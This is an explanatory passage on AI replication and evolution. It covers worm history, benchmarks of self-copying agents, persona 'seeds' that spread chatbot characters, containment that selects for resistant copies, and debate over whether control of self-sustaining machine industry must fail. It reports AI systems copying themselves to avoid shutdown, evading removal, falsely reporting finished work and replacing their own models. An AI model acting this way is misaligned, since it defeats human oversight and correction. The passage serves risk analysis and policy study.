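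Foresight would make the process less Darwinian, but it would not make it better for people. An AI could deliberately breed its successors for speed, or for success in its own projects, without considering human welfare, and the outcome could still be indifferent to humans. People would also find it harder to spot a mistake in the selection criteria if AI systems designed the tests as well as the models.

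Rana and Singh want risk assessments to cover whether the whole system around a model has acquired the ability to evolve, as well as what the model can do and whether it deceives people. For a company that uses AI to build AI, such an assessment could record who proposes each change, who writes the tests, who can reject a candidate, and how often a person has rejected one.

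## AI agents that copy themselves without human control

Every AI product in the previous section spread because somebody chose it, but computer viruses and worms spread whether or not anybody wants them. A virus attaches its code to programs or documents and travels when people share them, while a worm moves between computers over a network by itself. Such programs have been spreading outside laboratories for more than forty years, which makes them the closest precedent for AI agents that copy themselves without human control.

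### Worms, viruses and their authors

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 of them, though that number began as a guess. Morris had not written it to do damage. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy running, but one time in seven it kept running whatever the result, so that administrators could not keep it out by faking a copy. Copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The slowdown alerted administrators within hours, and many of them disconnected their machines, which cut the worm's spread short.

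The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached about 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, at least 75,000 in all. It had no instructions to do damage, but its copies sent out so much traffic that they clogged networks, which slowed the worm's own spread after about three minutes. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

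Neither worm evolved as it spread, because its copies did not differ in any way that mattered. Malware has changed enormously since 1988, but mainly because people rewrote it. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone, and *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) reports none known to have arisen without human engineering. One reason it gives is that ordinary software breaks easily. In artificial worlds like Avida, a program still works after at least several percent of random mutations, whereas code for ordinary PC processors tolerates mutations in only a fraction of a percent of its length.

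Many viruses alter their own code as they copy themselves, but the alterations change only how the code looks to a scanner, not how it behaves. Such disguises can still affect fitness, because some defences check the code's appearance. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that they cannot, since a defence that recognises the behaviour stops every variant. Yet they also describe a copy of the CIH virus that random corruption had damaged in an unimportant place, which could still replicate but which most scanners no longer recognised. A fault in Microsoft Word also produced thousands of corrupted variants of document viruses, and a variant could keep spreading as long as one copying command survived. So selection can act on accidental changes in malware, but Iliopoulos and colleagues had not seen it build up a new ability.

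Over longer periods, malware looks more like a changing community of species. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compared 25 years of malware history with the way one set of plants and animals replaces another in a habitat. He attributed the changes to disturbances in the computing environment, competition among malware and coevolution with antivirus software. Human programmers supplied nearly all the variation, but natural selection does not require variation to be random (see section 1). A language model could supply it instead if it could propose changes that worked, as GPT-4.1 mini did in Core War.

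### What tests of self-copying have measured

To copy itself, an AI agent (a language model plus the software that lets it act) must duplicate its files and start the copy on a machine powerful enough to run it. The copy must keep running if the original stops.

Pan, Dai and colleagues told 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto a second machine and gave each ten tries (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). A try succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end and could respond to a greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two did so in 70% of their tries. More capable models generally did better. One of the eleven systems used a model with only 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. The paper gives that system's success rate as 10% in one place and 30% in another.

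A 70% success rate would be more than enough for a population to grow. If every copy makes one attempt per round, the population grows by 70%, and defenders would then have to remove more than 41% of all copies each round to shrink it (1 − 1/1.7 ≈ 0.41). But the experimenters had supplied the second machine and its credentials. An agent outside the experiment would have to find or pay for its own machines, and would probably fail much more often.

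*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested more of the replication process. It divided self-replication into obtaining a model's weights (its parameters, stored as a file), obtaining money and computing power, getting copies running, and keeping them running while people try to regain control. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest versions. Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they could not pass the identity checks that banks use and had trouble setting up copies that would last. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI again found that models did well on the early stages and poorly on the later ones. It added that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to.

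Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies on it had conflicting results, partly because their tasks differed. Pan's systems had to start a single copy on a machine they had permission to use, whereas one AISI task required copies that could make further copies across a network. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and newer ones do better.

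In 2026, Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that AI agents could break into other computers and copy themselves there. But the test machines had weak defences, as The Decoder noted in *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

The most recent results concern small models on cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model, completed the whole sequence, as did stronger models. The tests left out some security steps, according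 to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at their past rate.

Zhou and Freeman think such a population might double only every few days but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would become a million in about two months, whereas the Slammer worm, at its initial rate, would have taken less than three minutes.

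Nearly all of these tests measured ability, because the experimenters told the systems to make copies. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system doing unrelated work discovered that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. AISI, by contrast, sometimes saw models refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, and others skip steps that seemed unethical or falsely report that they had finished. An agent doesn't need an inclination to copy itself if somebody releases it with orders to spread, as people have done with computer worms since the Morris worm.

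### Where variation would come from

Self-copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because error checking makes copies of a model's weights practically perfect, leaving no differences for selection to act on.

But agents have other parts that can change, including the prompt that sets out their task, the notes they keep about past work, and the tools they have written for themselves. Someone, or the agent itself, can also fine-tune the weights, training them a little further on new examples. If one copy finds a way to avoid a common error and saves it in its notes, any copies that receive those notes inherit the solution and may spread faster than copies without it. An animal cannot genetically pass on what it has learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists the inheritance of acquired traits and the ability to make improvements by design among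 the reasons AI could evolve faster than living things.

Collins (2026) reported in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that the testing company Irregular had seen agents replace their own underlying model without being told to. If an agent keeps its prompt and notes but swaps its model, the lineage continues through the prompt and notes, and the model is more like the machinery a virus uses in a host cell.

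Editable notes, unlike weights, can lose useful instructions if an agent rewrites them whenever it makes a copy, just as genes can be lost when copying is inaccurate. Suppose that 5% of copies lose a particular instruction in each generation. If the instruction had no effect on copying, only 36% of the lineage would still have it after 20 generations (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To persist, it has to increase copying by at least 5.3%, since 1.053 × 0.95 ≈ 1. This is Eigen's error threshold from section 2, applied to a memory file. An agent that copies its notes exactly and changes them only occasionally would avoid most of this loss and still produce variation.

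None of the self-copying tests measured this kind of evolution. To measure it, experimenters would have to let copies make copies for many generations, record which changes each copy inherited, and check whether the changes that helped copying became more common.

### Personas that users spread

Personas, the characters that chatbots play, have already spread without any model copying its own weights. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for users whose chatbots had seemed to awaken as conscious beings. The personas were strikingly similar. They produced long texts about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and encouraged users to awaken more of them. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. The rise came before the flattering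 update described in section 6, so that update cannot have started it.

Users spread the personas in two forms, which Lopez calls seeds and spores. A seed is a prompt that brings out a persona of this general type when someone pastes it into a chatbot. A spore is a record that lets one particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and about half worked.

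Seeds meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, at least roughly. Users and chatbots edit them, an edited seed can bring out a different persona, and people repost some seeds more than others. The text is the replicator, and it depends on both people and chatbots to spread. Some users also publish long manifestos in the hope that AI companies will include them in training data. If that worked, later models could produce similar personas without a seed.

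The personas' similarity is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because Lopez reports that GPT-4o often produced them without a seed, and one model talking to many people is likely to repeat itself. To tell copying from repetition, researchers would have to trace odd phrases from one seed to the next, as historians trace a scribe's mistakes through later manuscripts. Lopez was also searching for these accounts, so the number found can't be used to estimate how common they are among ChatGPT's users.

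Lopez considers most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforce users' false beliefs, but reports effects that range from preventing a suicide to causing one. A reader who commented on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that many users may think they are helping conscious beings in trouble, which would be misguided altruism and not parasitism. It could be both, since a cuckoo is a parasite even though the warbler that feeds its chick is behaving as a parent should. Whether a persona is parasitic depends on whether users end up worse off and whether their behaviour helps it spread.

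A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, discusses what the comparison with parasites predicts. The trade-off in section 3 suggests that, if selection is at work, widely reposted seeds should tend to be more harmful than personas that stay with one user. A persona that exists only in one user's conversations disappears if that user loses interest or becomes too ill to continue, while a seed that strangers repost within days loses much less when this happens. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 offers another test, because it removed the model on which most of these personas began. If the number of new personas collapsed afterwards, seeds were probably much less important than the model.

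### Containment that selects for resistance

In a feral population that took three days per generation, the variant in section 1 with a 1% advantage would need almost six years to go from one in a thousand to half the population. Attempts to remove the population could create much stronger selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that imperfect control of an evolving population undermines itself, because the copies that survive are those best able to get around it. They compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

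Suppose that copies multiply tenfold per round, and that defenders then remove 99% of ordinary copies but only 50% of a resistant type. Ordinary copies fall to a tenth of their number each round (10 × 0.01 = 0.1), while resistant ones increase fivefold (10 × 0.5 = 5). Start with one resistant copy and a million ordinary ones:

| Rounds completed | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
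| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5 | 100,005 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 10,025 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 1,125 |
| 4 | 100 | 625 | 725 |
| 5 | 10 | 3,125 | 3,135 |

After four rounds the resistant copies outnumber the rest, but the total population has fallen by more than 99.9%. Defenders who counted only the total would think they had nearly won. By the ninth round the population is almost twice its original size, and nearly every copy is resistant. Without the resistant copy, about one copy would remain after six rounds and the population would soon die out.

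The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether resistance exists or arises in time. As the ordinary population shrinks from a million to nothing, it makes about ten million new copies. If one new copy in ten million becomes resistant by accident, the chance of at least one resistant copy is about 63%. If defenders start when there are only 1,000 copies, the population makes about 10,000 new ones before it dies out, and the chance falls to 0.1%. Biologists face the same problem with the kill switches they build into engineered bacteria. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* notes that the odds of escape depend on the mutation rate and the population size, and that a population large enough to treat a field will almost certainly produce mutants that escape a switch relying on one gene.

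Defenders in this example can leave some survivors, although Müller and his co-authors say that control has to be complete. A type dies out if defenders remove more than 90% of it per round when copies multiply tenfold, or more than 50% when they double. Defenders have to exceed the threshold for *every* type. A second method of removal helps if resistance to one gives no protection against the other. At the mutation rate above, only one new copy in 100 trillion would become resistant to both at once. Doctors combine drugs against HIV and tuberculosis for this reason.

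The calculation is based on accidental mutations, so it may be too optimistic for AI. A copy that could work out why others were disappearing might deliberately change its own behaviour and share the change. Resistance would then arise much more often than once in ten million, and resistance to two methods might be only a little harder to acquire than resistance to one.

### Whether defenders would keep up

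Boudry accepts that efforts to remove self-replicating AIs would favour those that evade removal. He thinks somebody will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose, and that it would be very hard to eradicate. But he argues that defenders would adapt too, so this would not be the end of the world. Some computer viruses change their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up long before a virus reached every computer. He thinks a self-replicating AI would become an existential threat only if it improved itself so quickly that it won before anybody could respond.

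In the example above, the 50% removal rate does not stay fixed if defenders adapt. If they learn to remove 95% of resistant copies after the fourth round, those copies fall by half each round and the population dies out. The outcome depends on whether they learn this before a third type appears. The history of malware is encouraging, since no worm has disabled the internet for long. But that malware could not learn, and people had to write each new version. Zhou and Freeman expect AI replicators to be able to work out unfamiliar devices for themselves.

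Boudry's best argument is probably that feral systems would have to compete with well-behaved ones. Well-behaved AI can run openly in data centres on the fastest chips, while feral copies would be limited to hardware they could steal or hide in, and a model small enough for a television box is much weaker than the best available. But well-behaved systems need permission to enter a stranger's computer, even to clean it. Governments can grant this, as an American court did in 2021 when it let the FBI remove malicious code from hundreds of private servers, but the process takes time and the permission doesn't extend to other countries. Many cheap devices also never receive security updates, so defenders may know how to fix a flaw but have no way to install the fix.

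Feral AI might also stay tame for a while. One reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs, which descend from animals people bred, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. An escaped AI would similarly start with whatever restraint its training had given it. Judging by Spiegelman's RNA, how long each part of that restraint lasted would depend on how much it reduced copying. Politeness hardly reduces copying, so it might persist for many generations, but selection would act from the start against a habit of stopping when people say so.

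Feral AI could be dangerous without being especially intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no mind but manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects. For this reason, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the ability to evolve greater complexity may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence.

### The dispute over timing

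Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that, before the pandemic, people already knew how new diseases pass from animals to humans and could have regulated the risks more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all those routes, and notes that many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AI will cause trouble.

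Müller and colleagues base their view of how soon this could happen on the self-copying results and on how quickly models are improving. They also describe how deception could lead to evolution, if a system used it to gain leverage over people and then used that leverage to acquire new abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable changes. Boudry answers that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. That may be true of many chatbots today, but it would not be true of an agent whose copies lasted longer when they fooled the people looking for them.

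Müller and colleagues concede that any forecast of timing, including their own, is uncertain, because AI companies disclose little and progress in AI can speed up further progress. They argue that this uncertainty favours acting now, and appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry distrusts the principle, for the reason given in section 6, but allows that an exception for irreversible catastrophes, defended by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, might apply to AI.

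The two sides disagree less about policy than their argument suggests, since both want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Such a ban would block far fewer useful products than a ban on AI in general, because few of them need to copy themselves without permission. Timing matters more for burdensome measures, such as the complete central control over AI reproduction that Müller and his co-authors recommend. The newest self-copying results support their view that the ability is close, but don't show how quickly the copies would evolve.

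### Five properties that let a deployment evolve

A regulator who wanted to act on any of this would need to know which systems could evolve. Rana and Singh propose checking for five properties:

1. **Replication.** The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person's involvement.
2. **Heritable persistence.** Prompts, memories, tools, code, policies or small add-ons to the weights carry over from one instance to the next.
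3. **Variation.** The system changes through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging with other models, making tools or modifying itself.
4. **Selection pressure.** Rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales, survival or the evasion of controls affect which versions continue.
5. **Access to the environment.** The system can act through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an organisation's procedures.

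Heritable persistence, variation and selection pressure correspond closely to Lewontin's conditions. The other two properties concern who controls copying and how far the copies can reach. The cases in this section differ in which ones they have:

| | Replication | Heritable persistence | Variation | Selection pressure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm | Yes | Yes | Practically none | Removal and repairs | Machines with one flaw |
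| Systems tested by Pan and colleagues | When told to | Weights and code | Little | None, since the experimenters reset the machines | One supplied machine |
| Chatbot personas | Only through users | Seeds and spores | Edits by users and chatbots | Reposting | Through users |
| Feral agent with editable notes (hypothetical) | Yes | Weights and notes | Edits to the notes | Removal, competition for machines | Any device it can enter |

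Rana and Singh also cite Continual Harness, an agent that improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. It has persistence and variation, but it is a single agent rather than a population. It would become a population if it could start new instances that kept its improvements, which is a small technical change.

The list is a good guide to whether a system can evolve, but none of its properties concerns whether harming people helps or hinders a system's spread. Most of the thresholds that Rana and Singh propose are simple prohibitions and requirements. For example, an AI system should not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant should carry a digital signature that lets its developer revoke it. They would also require developers to keep lineage records of the prompts, memories and model changes each version inherited.

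These rules would work best where a few companies control the machines. A cloud provider could refuse to run an unsigned agent, and lineage records could help investigators find every descendant of a faulty version. Someone running downloaded weights at home could ignore the rules, and so could a copy that had already escaped, unless the device it reached was built to reject unsigned software.

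## Self-sustaining machine industry and the argument that it must become lethal

Escaped AI agents would still need people to make and power their computers, which could limit the harm they do (section 3). That limit would disappear if machines ran the mines, chip factories and power stations themselves. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research, argue that machinery able to maintain itself would eventually kill all organic life, even if its goals were good at first. An older fear concerned much smaller self-replicating machines, and engineers have worked out some of the limits on that danger.

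### Runaway nanotechnology

In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex of any size. He thought it could end poverty or, if people used it unwisely, lead quickly to ecological disaster.

The engineer Eric Drexler described a smaller kind of replicator in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He expected engineers to build microscopic machines that assemble products, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. He warned that if such machines could live off the natural environment, they might crowd out real plants or reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This scenario became known as grey goo. Drexler added that the replicators might be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable, which is close to what section 1 calls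 a human-indifferent outcome.

Replicators of this size are certainly possible, since If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* points out that algae are already solar-powered factories a micron wide that can double in number in less than a day. The harder question is how fast an artificial one could spread. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that the simplest machine able to digest living matter would need about 70 million atoms and could build a copy in about 100 seconds. If each finished part starts work at once, the time to grow from mass m to mass M is

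t = τ ln(M/m)

where τ is the time a machine takes to build its own mass. One machine weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and the carbon in all living things would supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of them. With τ at 100 seconds, t comes to 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

This leaves out distance and heat. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the planet, but a million release points would cut that to 40 minutes. Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that the machines give off 100 million joules for each kilogram of biomass they convert, or about 5 × 10²³ joules for all of it. In his simple model, an Earth 4°C warmer radiates roughly 10¹⁶ watts more into space. If the machines produce heat at that rate, the conversion takes 5 × 10²³/10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Faster replicators would heat the planet more and so be easier to notice, and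 above 100°C they would boil the organisms they were digesting.

The heat limit depends heavily on the energy figure. If the machines used a tenth of the energy, they could finish in about two months with the same warming. Freitas mentions an estimate a thousand times lower but knew of no design that could achieve it. Very slow replicators would have to consume biomass faster than ecosystems regrow it, which might be between 0.4% and 10% of the world's total each year.

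Replicators can also do harm without consuming living things. Freitas calculated that solar-powered machines built from common rock could match the mass of all living things in about 2.6 years, having turned roughly the top centimetre of the continents into machinery. Airborne machines would stop multiplying exponentially once they blocked one another's sunlight, but by then they would also be blocking the sunlight that plants need.

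Freitas thought an accidental outbreak highly unlikely, because a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would take long, deliberate effort to design. He also concluded that people could detect each of the scenarios he examined early enough to respond. But detection helps only if a defence is ready, and Freitas and Merkle accept that developing and deploying one would take significant effort.

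### Factories without free-living replicators

In 2004 Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) compared the factory they had in mind to a desktop printer, which cannot move around on its own. Such a factory would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of replicators, so manufacturers of ordinary products would have no reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Drexler did not claim that physics rules out grey goo, but he called it an "obsolete distraction" from the main danger, which he thought was what people might choose to do with powerful technology.

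Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes two safeguards for self-replicating machines. In a broadcast design, the machines store no instructions and must wait for an encrypted signal. In a "vitamin" design, they need a fuel or material that does not exist in nature. Either safeguard lets people control the machines' replication, as breeders do with animals, at least until somebody deliberately removes it.

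Phoenix and Drexler make a strong case against the risk of replicators escaping from ordinary manufacturing, but it doesn't cover an industry that is self-sustaining as a whole. No machine in a modern economy can copy itself, but together, with people's help, the machines make nearly every part that any of them needs. If they also took over the people's work, the industry could reproduce even though no single machine could. The designs, programs and factories within it could still compete to be copied.

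### The argument for substrate needs convergence

Landry and Ellen's argument concerns an industry of this kind. A substrate is the physical material of which something consists, such as silicon and metal for a computer and carbon compounds for an animal. Will Petillo summarised the argument, with Ellen's help, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without taking a position on whether it is true. His nine steps reduce to six:

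1. Parts wear out, so machinery that maintains itself has to keep making new ones. That means running its own mines, chemical plants and factories.
2. The parts change over time. The machinery learns new code, redesigns its hardware and connects existing parts in new ways, with some effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of these effects help to produce or preserve more of the parts that cause them. Those parts become more common, whatever purpose the machinery originally served.
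4. Machines need different physical conditions from organic life.
5. No control system can detect and correct all of these effects.
6. The machinery therefore changes the Earth to suit its own needs until nothing organic can live there.

In this argument, selection among the parts makes the system grow, even if the system as a whole is trying to prevent it. Unlike instrumental convergence (see section 1), the argument does not require an AI that wants to grow. Ellen compares this to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. The rat is far more intelligent than the parasite, but a cat still eats it, which allows the parasite to reproduce.

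Ellen thinks the comparison understates the problem, because a part that helps the machinery grow is not a parasite on it. The controls that protect people are more like parasites, since they use up resources and slow growth. Selection would then tend to remove these controls, much as it removed the genes from Spiegelman's RNA once copying no longer depended on them.

Petillo adds that one reason human industry has not destroyed the natural world is that people need it. Local collapses have taught them some caution. Self-sustaining machines would not suffer in the same way from losing soil, crops or breathable air.

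### Different needs and continued growth

The claim that machines need conditions deadly to people is less secure than Petillo's summary suggests. He calls it uncontroversial and gives the example of silicon wafers, whose production involves lethal temperatures and chemicals. Ellen observes that hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures than the human body. But a furnace can be lethally hot inside while the weather outside stays mild, and hardware that tolerates a condition doesn't necessarily benefit from it. Computers generally work better when they are cool, and chip factories need very clean air and water. Drier air with less oxygen would slow rust, so machines might gain something from an atmosphere that people could not breathe, though paint would protect them from rust much more cheaply.

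Continued growth is a better reason to expect harm. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. In Freitas's heat model, using 500 times as much would warm the Earth by about 4°C, and 2,600 times as much by about 19°C. If a nuclear-powered machine industry started at today's level of use and grew by 2% a year, it would reach the first level in about 310 years and the second in about 400. Solar power collected on Earth would add less heat, but at the same growth rate the industry would need all the sunlight that reaches the planet after about 460 years, leaving none for plants.

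These figures are close to Landry's estimate that selection among the parts of self-sufficient machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. He and Ellen give other reasons for it, however:

- The machinery would start with working code and factories, whereas organic life started from nothing.
- Standard parts allow a useful piece of code to spread without anyone rebuilding the hardware.
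- Factories can reproduce components in days to months, while people take decades to reproduce.
- The present Earth is much further from what machines need than from what organic life needs, so machines would change it more.

The first three reasons are good grounds for expecting machines to evolve faster than animals, but they are not enough to derive a figure of 500 years, which also depends on the length of a generation and the size of the advantage. If the machinery replaced its parts every month, a variant with a 1% advantage could go from one in a thousand to half the population in 58 years. If it replaced them every two years, the same change would take almost 1,400 years, and the variant would need a 2.8% advantage to spread that far in 500 years. Software could change much faster than either. The last reason could lengthen the estimate, since a larger change to the planet takes more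 work, although people would probably die well before the machinery completed it.

The energy calculation shows that a lethal outcome within 500 years is physically possible. But it assumes that growth continues, which a control system would be designed to prevent.

### Whether control must fail

In Petillo's summary, the central premise is that the control an AI would need to preserve its goals is always greater than the control available to "any system of any type". Several people who discussed the summary, including Ellen, agreed that the argument depends on this premise.

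The argument begins with the limits of prediction. Sensors miss things, and every model simplifies. Petillo contrasts a gas, in which the movements of molecules average out, with three bodies orbiting one another, where a small measurement error can grow until the forecast is useless. If the effects of a worldwide machine industry behave like the orbits, even an extremely intelligent system will make mistakes it can't foresee. More intelligence also means more components, and so more interactions to control. Petillo's conclusion holds only if the need for control grows faster than the ability to provide it.

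Unpredictability alone does not prove this. A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without predicting the weather, because it responds to changes in the room's temperature. Feedback control fails when corrections are too weak or too late, so a proof would have to show that one of these is unavoidable.

Petillo says that his summary omits the proof, and he aims only to show that the argument is plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that the reasoning uses unfamiliar terms and takes patience to follow, but did not provide it. Landry has offered a mathematical reason elsewhere. He argues that no program can predict, even approximately, whether an arbitrary program has a given property, and that an AI's safety is such a property.

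Landry's point resembles Rice's theorem, which rules out any single method for deciding, for *every* possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. But a control system does not have to judge every possible program. It can accept only changes that come with a proof it can check, although it would then reject many harmless improvements. A proof about a program also would not cover everything that the program's machines do to a river, a gap that Landry and Ellen rightly emphasise. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether control of a real industry must fail.

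### Escaped errors and accumulating errors

Even if some errors always escape control, they may not accumulate. Suppose that in each generation one component in a million changes in a way that favours growth at people's expense, and the change gives it a 5% advantage. If inspectors remove 10% of the changed components per generation, these level off at about 18 per million in the model in section 6. If inspectors remove only 4%, the changed components reach half the population after about 1,100 generations.

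To prove that control must fail, Landry and Ellen would need to show that the removal rate for some harmful type stays below the threshold, which is just under 5% in this example. Ellen expects the rate to stay that low because error correction, like the imperfect containment in section 7, favours variants that escape it. Ofria's programs in section 2 evolved this way, but he eventually found a measurement that stopped them, so selection for escape does not always make control fail.

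A change that is hard to see in a component may still have a visible effect on the world. If many small changes together make the air unbreathable, an instrument can measure the air even if nobody knows which machines are responsible. The engineers who introduced CFCs as refrigerants did not foresee the damage to the ozone layer, but scientists later detected it and governments phased the chemicals out. A control system could similarly slow all growth whenever conditions for people worsen, then look for the cause.

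This would not work if the damage became irreversible before anyone could measure it, or if the machinery no longer responded to the warning. The second possibility is more serious. People restricted CFCs because they needed the ozone layer, but self-sustaining machines would not need it. They would respond only while the part of the system that protected people still worked and could still control the rest. Whether selection can gradually eliminate that part depends on how its instructions and machinery are copied.

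### Checksums and what they leave out

Error correction can make accidental changes to stored instructions almost irrelevant. Before copying its instructions, a machine can check them by calculating a digest, a short number derived from the file, and comparing it with a protected record. A well-designed digest changes unpredictably if even one character of the file changes. Freitas and Merkle suggest building such a check into any self-replicating robot, so that a mutant halts its own construction. Nanotechnology guidelines they helped draft recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it completely.

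A randomly corrupted file has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance, or about one in 10⁷⁷, of passing a check against a 256-bit digest. If a trillion machines each checked a billion corrupted files every second for ten billion years, the chance that even one would pass is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Random mutation of checked files therefore can't drive the process that Landry and Ellen describe. The instructions also wouldn't decay past Eigen's error threshold, provided that the machinery kept comparing digests and discarding the files that failed.

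A digest can confirm that a file matches the approved version, but not that approving that version was wise. When the machinery learns something and updates its instructions, it calculates a new digest for the new version, and every faithful copy passes the check. Suppose the machinery approves 1,000 changes a day, and one in 100,000 has a harmful effect that its reviewers miss. It will then adopt three or four such changes a year, and more than 1,800 in 500 years, without any copying errors.

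Hardware can also pass on defects that do not appear in any file. Phoenix pointed out that a robot arm with a construction error might build other arms with the same error from an unchanged blueprint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, compared this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold without any change to their genes. Checking the blueprint's digest would not reveal the error, but a factory could catch many such errors by measuring new parts against a separate standard.

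One critic of the argument proposed that a large population of AI copies could check one another's software and switch off any that had changed. Another suggested 100 or even 10,000 layers of defence. Adding checkers helps enormously when they fail independently. If each of 100 checkers misses a flaw 1% of the time, all of them will miss it with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. But if they all share a blind spot that hides one flaw in 1,000, that fraction will get through however many layers there are. Copies of the same AI are especially likely to share blind spots. Using different designs would help, but it would also give selection more variety to act on.

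Ellen accepts that error correction works well for individual bits, but rightly denies that the same methods extend to viruses, mistaken beliefs or the combined effects of many factories. Error correction still narrows the mechanism behind his argument, which has to rely on changes that pass the machinery's own checks, defects in its hardware and interactions with its surroundings. An intelligent system could inspect all of these, though not perfectly.

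### Design against selection

Engineers can redesign a machine far faster than blind evolution would. Ellen replies that selection is more comprehensive than design, because it acts on every physical effect that influences survival, including those a designer overlooked. For example, a camera took much less time to develop than the eye, but it can't heal itself.

The eye took many millions of years to evolve, but designers could intervene much sooner. They could periodically rebuild every component from a protected master copy and scrap all the old ones, much like the single-cell bottleneck at the start of an animal's life. In 100 generations, a variant with a 1% advantage multiplies its share by only about 2.7. If it started at one in a million and the designers rebuilt everything after 100 generations, it would never exceed three in a million. Rebuilding would not help if the variant had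 entered the master copy, and it would not undo damage already done to the surroundings.

Machines may also produce fewer workable variants for selection to act on. According to Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009), Drexler argued that evolvable systems must regularly tolerate small, uncoordinated changes while remaining competitive. Organisms can do this, but in most machines a change to one part, such as the size of a gear, requires changes to neighbouring parts. According to a comment in Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution*, however, evolution takes place in the genome, not the body. A machine with rigid parts could therefore evolve if small changes to its blueprint produced other working designs. An AI that redesigned all the affected parts together would make this much easier, so Drexler's point applies mainly to accidental variation.

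Another critic cited falling birth rates as evidence that intelligent beings can resist selection for reproduction. People have done so for a few generations, but it is unclear how long this will last, since people who want large families still leave more descendants, and some of that desire may be heritable.

### Restraint, distance and foresight

Some critics doubt that a superintelligent system would allow any of this to happen, since it could run fewer factories, keep spare capacity for safety and refuse changes it did not understand. One critic called the system in Landry and Ellen's argument an "incompetent superintelligence". Petillo replied that the system fails because the task is impossible, not because it puts too few resources into it. That reply depends on the missing proof that the task is impossible.

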